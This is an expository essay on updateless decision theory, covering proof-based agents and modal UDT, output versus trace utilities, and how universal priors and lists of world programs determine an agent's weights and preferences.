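In Nesov's account, possible worlds come from the agent's proofs, not from the problem itself. Each one is an outcome Y in a statement "if A = X then the outcome is Y" that the agent proves. Each possible action leads to one such world. Only the world that follows from the actual action is real. The others are logically impossible, but they look consistent to the agent because it can't prove which actions it won't take. So the agent's designer only needs to define the utility of the actual world, not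 of the counterfactual ones.

The usual utility function is also something the agent derives. Nesov defines it as a function F with two properties:

- The agent can prove that F(A) = U.
- For each possible action X, the agent can prove that F(X) equals some particular possible utility.

In Newcomb's problem, F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000. The second condition excludes the constant function that always equals U, which trivially satisfies the first condition but is useless to an agent that doesn't know U. F is unique on the possible actions, because if two such functions gave different values for X, the agent could prove that A = X implies two different utilities, and therefore that it doesn't take X.

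This F maps each action to the utility it leads to, whereas an ordinary utility function takes outcomes as its input. Finding F is most of the work of making the decision.

### Provability logic

Later work removed line 1 of the halting-oracle agent and made its behavior much easier to calculate. It used provability logic, which is propositional logic with an extra symbol □, where □P means that PA proves P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the field drew on Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Löb's theorem of 1953.

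*Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2017) begins with an agent that is a single sentence, A. Another sentence, O, states that the good outcome occurs. A is true exactly when PA proves "if A then O". Readers were already discussing the post in 2014, before its cited date.

If O is A, PA can prove "if A then A", so A is true and the good outcome occurs. If O is the negation of A, then A is true exactly when PA proves "if A then not A", which is equivalent to "not A". If PA did prove this, A would be true and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA doesn't prove it, A is false, and the good outcome occurs in this case too.

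The general version, modal UDT, has a finite number of actions and outcomes. It lists every provable statement of the form "if I take this action, that outcome occurs", and takes an action that provably leads to the best outcome on the list. It has no explicit chicken rule. Suppose PA proves that the agent won't take some action. PA then proves that this action leads to the best possible outcome, so that outcome is on the list. The agent takes an action that provably leads to it, perhaps a different one. Since the agent takes that action and PA is sound, the best outcome occurs, so spurious proofs can exist but can't make the result worse.

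*From halting oracles to modal logic* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein, shows how to translate an oracle agent and its world into formulas of this logic. Each formula refers to itself only inside □, so a standard theorem lets us replace it with an equivalent formula that doesn't refer to itself at all. An ordinary program can determine whether the new formula is true. So we can calculate, without an oracle, what the agent would do in any world that we can express in this logic.

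The same algorithm is less reliable when it evaluates another agent's options. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider an agent that always returns Low, in a world where High is the best action and Med the second best. PA easily proves that this agent doesn't return Med, so it also proves, vacuously, that if the agent returns Med, it gets the best outcome. A search that tests Med before High will therefore identify Med as the best action.

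Fallenstein proved that modal UDT does as well as any agent could on a large class of problems, provided that its proof system is strong enough. These are problems where PA can prove that the outcome depends only on which action the agent takes, and not on the rest of its code. In the original proof, the agent gets an extra axiom specifying which outcome each action leads to, which comes close to giving it the answer. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that this axiom can be replaced by a sufficiently strong statement about the consistency of PA, which doesn't mention the problem. Fallenstein, Kenny Easwaran and Nate Soares had earlier proved a version for agents that search only proofs of limited length and need no oracle.

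No single proof system is strong enough for every problem of this kind. For any theory of this type, we can write a world that computes what the theory would do and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else.

The result also fails when the world depends on what PA can prove about the agent. One world might give a good outcome exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and another exactly when PA proves that it takes action 2. Patrick LaVictoire and Herreshoff showed that no agent of this type gets the good outcome in both. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent would get the same answers in both worlds and act the same way. So if PA proved that the agent acts differently in the two worlds, it would also prove its own consistency. Gödel showed that PA can't do this unless it is inconsistent.

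A more troubling example comes from *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*:

```
U():  if A() == 1:  return 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise 0
      else:         return 5

A():  if PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 10":  return 1
      else:                                     return 2
```

Assuming that A() = 1 leads to the conclusion that U() returns 0, even though PA is consistent and it therefore seems clear that action 1 would yield 10. If A() = 1, then PA proves that action 1 yields 10. PA also proves that this proof exists, so it proves that A() = 1, and therefore that U() = 10. Since U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so U() returns 0.

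This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if A() = 1 then U() = 0". The agent returns 2 and gets 5. The chicken rule wouldn't help, because PA never proves that A() ≠ 1. Still, the conditional seems to be the wrong answer to what would happen if the agent returned 1. So proofs give "what would happen if" an exact meaning, but it isn't always the meaning we want.

### What the single number leaves out

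We can predict much more about what an agent will do from Slepnev and Nesov's version than from Dai's formula. Dai's agent takes one box if its mathematical intuition gives sensible probabilities, while Slepnev's agent can be proved to take one box. Slepnev's agent can also recognize any program that provably returns the same output as A(), so no one has to mark the copies of the agent in the world program.

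We can write Dai's examples in this form as well. Counterfactual mugging needs an agent that responds to an input, but A() can return a whole policy f, as in UDT1.1. With a perfect predictor, the world program is:

```
U():  f = A()
      if f("heads") == "pay":  return 0.5 * 0 + 0.5 * 10100
      else:                    return 0.5 * 100 + 0.5 * 100
```

The agent can prove that a policy of paying yields more, so it pays, as Dai's agent does. Preferences that aren't separable are no harder to write. If the agent should want two programs to return matching bits, we make U() run both and return 1 if the bits match.

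However, U() now combines the weights of heads and tails with the probability p that the predictor is right, while Dai's definition keeps them separate. Slepnev's agent can't represent a probability about how a program runs. If U() contains the predictor's actual code, the agent has to prove what the predictor does. If U() contains the number p instead, then p is part of the agent's preference, like the weights, and studying the predictor won't change it.

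The agent also has to prove an exact utility for every action. If one of those utilities depends on a distant digit of pi, an agent with limited time may not find a proof, even though it could easily give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. An oracle would find the digit at once, but it can't help when PA has no proof either way. Dai's formula allows for uncertainty in both cases.

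## Valuing a program's output or valuing how it runs

Slepnev's agent cares only about the number that U() returns, while Dai's utility function can depend on every step of a program's run. The difference matters because two runs with the same output can contain very different events.

### Output utilities and trace utilities

Let out(Ei) be what program Pi returns in history Ei, or the symbol ⊥ if it never returns anything. Dai's utility function U is an output utility if there is some function V such that

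U(E1, E2, …) = V(out(E1), out(E2), …)

for every vector of histories that McAllister's formula sums over. If there is no such V, then U is a trace utility. A trace utility gives different numbers to at least two vectors with the same outputs.

The agent doesn't choose which programs are on its list. Suppose P1 returns 0 at once, P2 simulates a town for a thousand years and then returns 0, and neither depends on the agent. Their traces are very different, but each stays the same under every policy. Someone might be glad that P2 is on the list, but the agent can't do anything about it. To test the two kinds of utility, we need programs whose traces depend on the agent's choice.

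### Programs that return the same output

Here the agent decides whether the town exists:

```
P():  if S("town") == "simulate":
          simulate a town for a thousand years
      return 0
```

P() returns 0 either way, so an agent with an output utility is indifferent, whether the townspeople would be happy or miserable. An agent with a trace utility can rank a happy town above no town, and no town above a miserable one.

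In the next program, the agent chooses between two ways of getting the same answer:

```
Q(question):  if S("method") == "simulate":
                  return simulate(person, question)
              else:
                  return table[question]
```

The simulation works through the person's thoughts about the question, while the table lists the answer the person would give. We should be indifferent between the two methods if we only want the answer, but not if we care whether someone is thinking about the question.

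It also matters where the table comes from. If the questions are 100 bits long, the table has 2^100 entries, or more than 10^30. If Q fills in the table by simulating the person's response to every possible question, choosing the table leads to vastly more simulated thinking than choosing the simulation. If the entries are already in Q's source code, choosing the table leads to none. Unlike an output utility, a trace utility can assign different values to all these cases.

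A third program calls the agent and ignores its answer:

```
D():  S("question")
      return 0
```

The answer appears in D's trace but doesn't affect its output. D's output does depend on whether S halts on "question", because D never returns 0 if S doesn't halt. A commenter under *Controlling Constant Programs* wrote a similar program for Parfit's desert problem. It checks whether the agent would pay, then "superfluously" calls the agent again, and returns 10,000 or 0. The extra call represents the traveler's actual choice in the city. An agent that cares only about the output wouldn't mind if someone deleted that call, as long as the call always halts.

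D also raises a problem for trace utilities, because its trace includes the steps that S takes to reach its answer. To evaluate answering "no", the mathematical intuition has to estimate how D would run if S returned "no", but this supposition doesn't specify which steps S would take. Many versions of S could implement the same policy, and Dai's formulas compare outputs or policies, not versions of S. Fallenstein's optimality result for modal UDT doesn't cover this case either, because D's trace depends on more than the agent's action. An output utility avoids this problem with D, because D returns 0 whatever steps S takes.

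### Programs that never halt

A program that loops forever doing nothing and a program that simulates an endless inhabited universe both have the output ⊥, so an output utility can't distinguish them. If our universe corresponds to a program that never halts, its output is ⊥ whatever the agent does, and an agent that cares only about this output has no reason to choose one action over another.

One solution is to let programs print as they run and count everything they print as output. In *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, a 2015 post under the name Squark, Kosoy treats a universe as an infinite sequence of bits and defines utility on these sequences. In the comments, Kosoy is explicitly willing to allow universes that never halt. If a program prints every state it passes through, its output contains as much information as a trace.

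Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, instead define a computational universe as an assignment of an output to every program under consideration. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), the host asks about programs that never return anything. Kosoy answers that the agent can imagine that they have some output, but it will never see evidence of what that output is, so the agent will remain uncertain.

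This does not harm the agent's predictions, but an invented 0 or 1 contains no information about what happens in an endless universe. To value those events, the agent needs other programs that halt and output information about parts of that universe.

### The argument for outputs

The main argument for output utilities has three premises:

1. What an agent values about a computation shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to describe or run it.
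2. A program's trace depends on such choices, including the programming language, the compiler and the machine model.
3. Its output doesn't, because all programs that compute the same function return the same output for the same input.

The conclusion is that utility should depend on outputs and not on traces.

A program's trace can vary with the compiler and the machine that runs it. Some compilers replace a loop like the one in program A, which adds the numbers from 1 to n, with a formula like the one in program B. The two programs can then have the same trace after compiling, although their source code describes different steps. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, but a machine with two tapes needs only on the order of n.

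P() is a more serious case. Compilers often delete steps that they can prove don't affect the result, so a sufficiently good compiler could delete the town. The townspeople would be in the trace if we ran the source code line by line, but not if we compiled it first.

We can't settle which trace is the right one by inspecting a computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians study by defining objects such as Turing machines, from concrete computation in physical systems like computers and brains. Dai's histories are abstract and exist only relative to a definition of what counts as a step.

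A defender of traces can reply that the agent's designer only has to pick one language and one machine. The compiled version of P() is then a different program with its own trace. This choice is arbitrary but not contradictory, and UDT already involves arbitrary choices. The universal prior, for example, depends on the choice of machine, which Kosoy says in the 2015 discussion is as arbitrary as the choice of utility function. However, changing the machine changes the prior's weights by at most a bounded factor, whereas changing the compiler can remove the whole town from the trace.

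Outputs also depend partly on convention. The output 1010 might mean ten or one thousand and ten, and Kosoy's 2015 utility function needs a rule for translating bits into histories. The third premise is therefore true only once we have agreed how to read outputs. This weakens the premise less than it may seem to, because a reversible translation between two notations loses no information, while a compiler can discard most of a trace.

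Even if we accept all three premises, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because they also permit a utility function that depends on the features of a trace that survive every acceptable change of language, compiler or machine. But this requires deciding which changes are acceptable, and most programmers would accept a compiler that deletes unused calculations.

### A function or a program?

A related disagreement came up in the 2010 forum discussion of Slepnev's world program. One commenter suggested that preference is perhaps better captured by a function than by a program, since many programs compute the same function. The choice of program matters because Slepnev's agent has to prove theorems about the program's source code, not just run it. With limited resources, the agent might prove something about one program and fail to prove it about another, even if both would return the same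 result whatever the agent did.

Nesov disagreed. The world program defines a single constant and not a function, and what matters is how it defines that constant. We can see why by comparing the Newcomb program with this one:

```
K():  return 1000000
```

Slepnev's agent takes one box, so the Newcomb program returns 1,000,000, just as K() does. But an agent with K() as its world program has no reason to take one box, because K() returns a million whatever the agent does. The agent therefore needs to know the program's code as well as the constant it returns. A comment on Nesov's follow-up post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, recommends a similar distinction between the symbol for a constant and the value it stands for.

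Nesov's reply is right about constants, but it doesn't support trace utilities. His agent examines the code only to find out how the returned number depends on its decision. It would act the same way with any other world program for which it could prove the same conditionals. The commenter's point about limited resources still holds, because a dependence that is obvious in a simple program can be hard to find in a convoluted one.

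### The argument for traces

The argument for trace utilities starts from what people care about:

1. People value some things that happen over time, such as a friendship or a life without pain, and not only what remains at the end.
2. If a program represents the world, these things are part of its trace.
3. A program can run in two ways that contain different lives but end with the same output, as P() does.

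It follows that an output utility over such a program must give the same number to some worlds that people value differently.

This argument is persuasive for P(), because a utility function that depends only on the program's output, 0, won't satisfy anyone who cares about the townspeople. In the AXRP interview, Kosoy gives a similar reason for valuing computations: if a computation is a person suffering, an agent can care about whether the universe runs it.

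Denying that a simulated town contains any lives disputes a particular view about simulations. Dai treats our universe as a program, so on his view our own lives are part of a trace too. A better reply is that P() is a badly chosen program. If we care about the townspeople, the list should include a program whose output describes them.

### Programs that print a trace

For any program P, we can construct a program P\* that imitates P one step at a time, records each state, and returns the full list of states when P halts. If we record only the running total, A\*(4) returns (0, 1, 3, 6, 10). If we record each result of B's arithmetic, B\*(4) returns (5, 20, 10).

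Now take any trace utility U for P. We can define an output utility V for P\* that gives each list of states the number that U gave to the corresponding trace:

V(output of P\*) = U(trace of P).

If we do this for every program on the list, and the mathematical intuition treats P and P\* consistently, the agent ranks all policies as it did before. The list that D\* returns includes S's answer, so the answer now affects an output.

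If P never halts, P\* never returns its list. We can instead use a separate program for each whole number t, which runs P for t steps and returns the resulting state. Each of these programs halts, and together their outputs contain the whole trace.

Dai's urn program in *Towards a New Decision Theory* already does something like this on a small scale. After every draw, it prints the score so far, the color of the ball and the agent's prediction. This output includes everything the agent cares about, though it isn't a full trace.

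Kosoy and Appel use a more elaborate version for cellular automata, such as Conway's Game of Life, in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the states of nearby cells. Their program takes the states of a region of cells and returns the state of a single cell some number of steps later. A history therefore consists of many outputs from the same program on different inputs, rather than a single output.

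So output utilities can express any preference about traces, if we can change the list of programs. But this reply gives up the main advantage of outputs. A\* and B\* compute different functions even though A and B compute the same one. Changing the compiler or the machine model changes the trace of P and therefore the output of P\*, so the agent's preferences are as arbitrary as they were with a trace utility.

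The reply also means that the list of programs, along with the utility function, determines what an agent can care about. Two agents might both value only outputs, but if one lists P and the other lists P\*, only the second can care about the town. We can't say whether outputs are enough to express someone's values until we know who chooses the programs and what they are allowed to choose.

Printing doesn't satisfy every preference about how a program runs. Suppose the agent can choose whether A\* computes (0, 1, 3, 6, 10) by addition or copies it from a table. The output is the same either way, as in the choice between the simulation and the table. Someone who wants a history to happen, not merely to appear in a list, still needs a trace utility or another program that records what A\* does.

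No program can avoid this by outputting a complete list of its own states. Its final state includes its output, so the output would have to contain a copy of itself as well as all the earlier states, which no finite string can do.

### Dai's question about hidden computation

In the comments on *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* in 2015, Dai raised the issue of events that a program computes but doesn't print. Kosoy's agent weights universes by the universal prior, and any part of a universe can itself count as a universe. A program might compute our universe but start printing only at a later time. The period just after that time then gets extra weight, which is larger if the starting time has a short description.

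Dai's example is a period starting 3^^^3 seconds after the universe begins. This number is a tower of exponents with more than seven trillion 3s, but it takes only a few characters to write. Suppose the program for a universe is 100 bits long, and it takes 20 more bits to make it start printing at that second. The new program has a weight of 2^(−120), about a millionth of the original program's weight. A typical number of similar size has no short description, so a program that started printing at that second would have practically no weight.

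Dai saw no reason to care so much more about times that are easy to describe. Kosoy suggested imagining a universal machine that runs on random bits and outputs universes. Periods with simple starting times would often appear at the beginning of an output. Dai asked how we know that reality is like this, which universal machine is involved, and why we should care only about the output bits and not the internal computations. A program that prints the universe from second 3^^^3 onward still has to compute all the seconds before it. If we cared about that computation too, Dai argued, we would care much less about the printed period by comparison.

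Suppose a program computes a million seconds of history without printing them and then prints the next ten. An output utility gives the program's whole weight to those ten seconds. An agent that spread the weight evenly over all the seconds in the trace would give those ten seconds about 0.001% of the weight.

The argument assumes that the program can't compute a later state without computing the earlier ones. Some programs can, such as program B, which finds the sum of the first million numbers without calculating the earlier sums. If a universe repeats every twelve seconds, a program can also find its state at second 3^^^3 without computing the whole history. But for a universe with no such shortcut, Dai is right that the earlier history has to be somewhere in the trace.

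Kosoy doesn't answer the question about internal computations in that discussion. In the next reply, Kosoy quotes only the question about which machine is involved, and suggests that only the product of the utility function and the weights is meaningful, so changing the machine amounts to changing the utility function. One could extend this answer to say that ignoring hidden computation is just another preference. That would make the preference permissible, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to have it. Kosoy's follow-up post, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), turns to how discovering a theory of physics lets an agent simplify its decisions.

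The program that prints the universe from the beginning is also on the list and has a larger weight, which is a partial answer that neither of them gives. The hidden seconds are therefore not entirely left out, although an agent that discounts later events may give most of them very little value. The agent does ignore the second program's repetition of the same history. That repetition matters only if running a history twice is better or worse than running it once. An agent that thinks it is has a reason to care about hidden computation, while an agent that counts each history only once can object to the extra weight on second 3^^^3 but not to the missing repetition.

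Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later framework, uses a loss function that depends on which computations the physical universe realizes, as well as on their outputs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that under the underlying view, it doesn't matter where or how the universe instantiates a computation. A suffering person inside a larger calculation can therefore affect the loss even if the calculation outputs nothing about them.

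## Where the list of programs and their weights come from

An agent that values only outputs can care about a simulated town only if its list includes a program whose output describes the town. Dai's definition does not specify which programs belong on the list. *Towards a New Decision Theory* mentions several possibilities, from a few programs hard-coded by a designer to all of mathematics.

### Four ways to fill the list

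The simplest method is for a designer to write the programs in by hand, as Dai does for counterfactual mugging. This works in a thought experiment because the story specifies the world program. In the real world, nobody knows which program to write, and the agent gives no weight to anything missing from the list. A commenter under Dai's post wrote that human preferences are part of the structure of human minds and are too big for programmers to state explicitly.

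A designer who is unsure which program our universe corresponds to can list every candidate that fits known physics. Dai says such a designer has to specify preferences for all of them. Physical theories often describe how a universe evolves but not how it started, so programs with the same laws and different starting states all stay on the list. Known physics may also be wrong, and if a later experiment refuted the laws behind the list, the agent would go on optimizing programs that don't describe its world.

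Listing all programs avoids this. Kosoy does so in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, using the universal prior for the weights. The list then includes whatever physics the agent discovers, unless no program can compute the universe. But the weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and the agent has to find what it values inside programs not written for that purpose.

Dai's third example draws on the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who has proposed that every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Tegmark calls the collection of all these structures the Level IV multiverse. For an agent in such a multiverse, Dai suggests a utility function over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory, which are sentences joined by "and". These conjunctions can express Dai's vectors of histories, as in "P1 has history E1 and P2 has history E2", but they can also describe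 structures that no program generates. The agent would try to optimize all of mathematics, or at least the parts that depend on its decisions and that it can reason about.

Dai recommends this as the default setting for a general decision theory. We can't rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and we might care about some of them even if they don't. But someone would first have to solve the theory's two open problems for mathematics as a whole: logical uncertainty and the translation of human preferences.

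Kosoy thinks it is far from clear how to define the collection of all mathematical models, and uses infinite binary sequences instead. An agent's perceptions over any finite time fit into finitely many bits, so Kosoy argues that the agent can safely ignore realities too large to encode as such a sequence. This is a good argument about predicting observations but a weaker one about preferences, since people can care about things they will never perceive.

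### Programs the agent can't affect

Most programs on a list of all programs have nothing to do with the agent. If its preferences are separable, these programs cancel out when it compares policies, like the orders beginning with a white ball in Dai's urn example. Suppose P1 contains the agent and has a weight of 0.001, while P2 prints digits of pi and has a weight of 0.999. One policy leads to a utility of 10 in P1 and another leads to 4. P2 contributes a utility of 50 either way. The totals are

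0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 50 = 49.96 and 0.001 × 4 + 0.999 × 50 = 49.954.

The difference of 0.006 comes entirely from P1, although P2 has 999 times the weight.

This can fail when preferences are not separable. If the agent wants its own bit to match another bit that depends only on a distant digit of pi, it can't ignore the program that computes the digit.

Even with separable preferences, the agent has to work out which of infinitely many programs depend on it. People instead make decisions by forming a theory of how the world works and acting on it.

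### How a theory of physics shortens the sum

Kosoy's expected utility is a weighted sum over all universes and doesn't refer to any particular physics. The follow-up post, *The Role of Physics in UDT*, shows how an agent that never updates can still use a physical theory.

Suppose the agent's observations lead it to a theory T. Kosoy simplifies the problem by considering only the part of the policy that covers inputs containing those observations. The agent treats all the universes where T fails as contributing a constant C, whatever it does. The value of a partial policy f is then roughly

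C + the expected utility of f over the universes that T describes.

To calculate the second term, the agent needs weights for those universes, so T has to include both laws and a distribution over initial conditions. Kosoy calls this distribution a cosmology. In a cellular automaton, for example, each cell could start in an independent random state.

This first attempt fails because the utility function and the theory may encode the same universe differently. Suppose the agent wants gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid in Conway's Game of Life. In its utility function, 1 means a live cell, but in T it means a dead cell. When the agent applies its utility function to T's sequences, it misreads every cell and can't tell which policy makes more gliders. The full sum over all programs avoids this problem because it also contains the same universes with every bit flipped.

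Kosoy's repair is to add a set of short, fast programs that re-encode sequences, including one that leaves them unchanged. If a program prints a universe x, then combining it with a re-encoder r gives a longer program that prints r(x). The extra length reduces the weight by a factor of 2 to the power of minus the length of r. The approximation becomes

C + Σ 2^(−length of r) · (expected utility of r(x) over the universes x that T describes, given f),

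where the sum runs over the re-encoders. If the program that flips every bit is 10 bits long, its term has a factor of only 1/1,024. But this is the term in which the agent's actions change the number of gliders it counts, so it decides which policy is best. Multiplying all the differences between policies by 1/1,024 doesn't change their order.

The re-encoders have to be fast because the agent is uncertain about mathematics too. Kosoy compares this to an agent that doesn't know the value of a complicated constant. It can assume that the expected value of twice the constant is twice the constant's expected value, because doubling a number takes almost no computation.

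These approximations are plausible but unproven, and using the constant C is a substantial assumption because it ignores any link between the agent's decision and universes with different physics. In ordinary counterfactual mugging, both results of the coin flip are consistent with the same physics, so the agent still pays. But Omega might instead be in a universe with different physics and reward agents there if they would pay in ours. The approximation leaves out this reward, while the full sum might give it enough weight to make paying worthwhile.

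### Beliefs or degrees of caring

We have been multiplying utilities by weights without deciding what the weights mean. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers four interpretations and finds problems with all of them:

| What the weights represent | Dai's main worries |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about which possible world is the real one | It seems arbitrary which world is real, and we know nothing about what determined it |
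| Beliefs about which world I am in, if all of them are real | Before observing anything, I have no reason to favor one world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| How real each world is | It seems arbitrary that some worlds are more real than others |
| How much I care about each world, if all of them are real | The weights are still arbitrary, and choosing them becomes another hard problem about values |

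Weights that represent beliefs before any observation should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains information. The universal prior, for example, contains information about which universal machine we used. Evolution may have built useful information into our genes, but Dai argues that if evolution works like Bayesian updating, it also needed a prior to start from. He leans toward interpreting the weights as how much we care about each program, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

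An agent's behavior can't tell us which interpretation is correct. Suppose policy f achieves something in P1 and nothing in P2, and policy g does the reverse. Ruth and Omar evaluate them as follows:

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of P1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Utility of f in P1 | 10 | 15 |
| Weight of P2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Utility of g in P2 | 20 | 10 |
| Total for f | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total for g | 5 | 5 |

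Ruth thinks P1 is three times as likely to be real as P2. Omar gives them equal weight, but he values what f achieves in P1 more than Ruth does and what g achieves in P2 less. They'll make the same choice here and in any other case where their products of weight and utility match. This is why Kosoy suggests that only the product is meaningful. To separate the factors, we would need an independent way to compare utilities in different programs.

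The interpretations differ on whether the weights can be mistaken. A commenter asked Dai, if they can't be, why we shouldn't adopt a "wishful thinking" prior that favors worlds where everything works out for us. Dai replied that people don't actually care only about those worlds, and that by the same reasoning we should change our utility functions so that everything has infinite utility. He asked whether the commenter would start buying lottery tickets if convinced that all possible worlds are real. Someone who wouldn't buy them may already care more about simple worlds.

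In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Benya (2014) discusses what follows if all possible experiences exist. Our world is then probably a complicated one that merely looks simple, but we would still be right to act as if it were simple if we care more about what happens in simple worlds.

A commenter there, kokotajlod, objected that this argument could be used to defend any theory. Suppose someone believes that everything physically possible happens somewhere, and also that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. They could defend their belief in the teapot by saying that they care more about their copies in solar systems with teapots. Scott Garrabrant, who defended the caring view, conceded that there is no objective difference between this case and his own. He compared his preference for simple worlds to his view that killing is bad, which he doesn't think is true merely because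 he believes it.

Kokotajlod then imagined two groups that use different simplicity priors and therefore expect different results from a particle collider. If weights are degrees of caring, the experiment can't settle their disagreement, because the group that expected the wrong result can say that it just happens to be in a more complicated world. This is a real problem for the caring view, since we normally think a failed prediction gives us a reason to change our minds, not just information about where we are.

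People who accept the caring view may not care about simplicity. David Matolcsi, in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), says one could just as well rank universes by how dramatic they are, giving a weight of 1/2 to the most dramatic, 1/4 to the next and so on. He puts only about 0.1% of his caring on weightings by mathematical simplicity. But he has some idea of how to improve a simple world and almost no idea of how to affect the most dramatic one, so he estimates, with numbers he admits are made up, that only about 1% of his influence on what he values comes from weightings not based on simplicity. He therefore mostly acts as though the world is simple, for much the same reason that an agent can ignore a program that prints digits of pi.

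Another 2026 post, *PSA*, proposes dropping weights and adding up everything we care about, using a number system in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity. But the total would depend on the order of addition, and *PSA* concedes that the only principled order might come from a universal machine.

### The choice of universal machine

A universal machine U can run programs written for another universal machine V if we put an interpreter in front of them. If the interpreter is c bits long, every V-program of n bits becomes a U-program of n + c bits, so each output has at least 2^(−c) times as much weight on U as on V. An interpreter for U-programs on V gives a similar bound in the other direction, so changing the machine changes every weight by at most a fixed factor.

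This factor does limited harm to prediction. Kosoy says it also becomes negligible for agents that work with large amounts of evidence. A commenter under *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* objected that we can't get evidence about utilities as we can about probabilities. The objection is strongest when an agent receives the same input in two programs. If a new machine makes P2 one bit shorter and leaves P1 unchanged, P2's weight doubles. Ruth's total for g then rises from 5 to 10, above the 7.5 for f, and no observation that is the same in both programs will undo the change.

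Matolcsi gives another example in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). Some universal machine has "Bigfoot is standing in the next room" built into its programming language. With unlimited evidence, its predictions would eventually agree with ours, but we may want to decide whether to open the door before then.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how badly a universal prior can affect AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by that prior. They take any computable policy, however foolish, and construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever deviates, it enters what they call hell, where it gets no reward from then on.

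Giving this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplying the original universal prior by 0.005 produces another universal prior. While the agent obeys the policy, both parts predict the same observations, so nothing it sees makes hell less likely. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value of at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. No environment's weight has fallen by more than a factor of 200, which is less than 2^8, so changing the weights by a bounded factor can still completely change what an agent does.

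In another construction, the machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all programs, the actions make no difference, so an agent with a lifetime of m steps considers every policy equally good. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no programs of m bits or fewer. But there is no generally accepted definition of a natural machine, and they conclude that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of machine.

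Their theorems are about AIXI, not UDT, but a UDT agent with the same weights and rewards would also follow the foolish policy, because that policy has the highest expected value from the start. If the weights are beliefs, the agent has a badly mistaken belief that it will never correct. If they measure how much the agent cares about each program, it isn't mistaken, but its designer has given it values that hardly anyone would endorse. Either way, the designer has to choose the machine as carefully as the utility function.

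Dai suggests that complexity limits how much we can care about a world but doesn't determine how much we should. The interpreter argument implies that a computable weighting that takes k bits to describe can't give any output more than about 2^k times its universal weight, but it can give much less, or even none. Dai wrote in the discussion under Benya's post that we can't distribute our care too differently from some universal prior, because our brains contain a finite amount of information. An agent that used such a prior might therefore look fairly reasonable to us while having "the wrong values from our perspective".

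The limit is extremely loose. If someone's values take a million bits to describe, the limit allows them to give a world up to 2^1,000,000 times its weight in the universal prior. Matolcsi's preference for dramatic worlds could easily fit within that. Dai thought that the universal prior might be a distraction, and that we first need to understand what it means for someone to have certain values.

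### Universes that no program can compute

The universal prior also gives no weight to hypotheses in which the universe contains something uncomputable. Dai objected to this in the 2015 discussion with Kosoy. One could give the universal machine a halting oracle, but Dai didn't know how to make an agent care about all possible mathematical structures.

Kosoy replied by imagining an alien artifact that seems to be a halting oracle, and whose answers all agree with those we can prove in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Kosoy argued that the simplest explanation is that the artifact looks for ZFC proofs, not that it is a halting oracle. Such a search would sometimes run forever, but Kosoy was more willing to allow universes that never halt than uncomputable ones.

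Dai then supposed that the artifact always answers within a fixed time, and gives reasonable answers even to questions that ZFC cannot settle. Kosoy said it might be using a stronger theory. Dai answered that any such theory would also fail to settle some questions, so enough tests could rule out all the simple theories. It should then become increasingly likely that the artifact is a true oracle, unless we started by giving that a probability of zero.

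Kosoy admitted attacking the question from the wrong angle and offered a different argument. An infinite binary sequence x is testable if some program can read any sequence bit by bit and keep revising a probability that approaches 1 if the sequence is x and 0 otherwise. Kosoy claimed that every testable sequence is computable.

The proof, which Kosoy offered to supply, can be short. If we feed the program x, its probability stays above 1/2 after some step N. If we feed it any other sequence, the probability must fall below 1/2 at some step after N, when the program has read only finitely many bits. To find the first bit of x, we can try longer and longer strings and discard those that make the probability fall to 1/2 or below after step N. After a finite time, all the remaining strings begin with the same bit. We can find the later bits in the same way, so x is computable.

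The correct answers of a halting oracle, written in order, form an uncomputable sequence, so no computable test can confirm them in this sense. But this doesn't show that uncomputable universes don't exist, or that we shouldn't care about them. Dai wanted much stronger arguments before building the assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it. If weights represent caring, giving these universes zero weight is also hard to defend, because the agent wouldn't care at all about anyone living in them.

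### Should an agent care about the multiverse?

Cole Wyeth, in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), doubts that agents should think about all these universes. His main objection is that he sees no direct reason to believe in a mathematical multiverse. Agents reason about many possible computations in order to succeed in the real universe, and he suspects that people have mistaken this way of reasoning for a feature of reality. He also doubts that any effective, tractable agent could form preferences over a mathematical multiverse, and he expects that agents that cared only about our universe would locally outcompete any agent that did.

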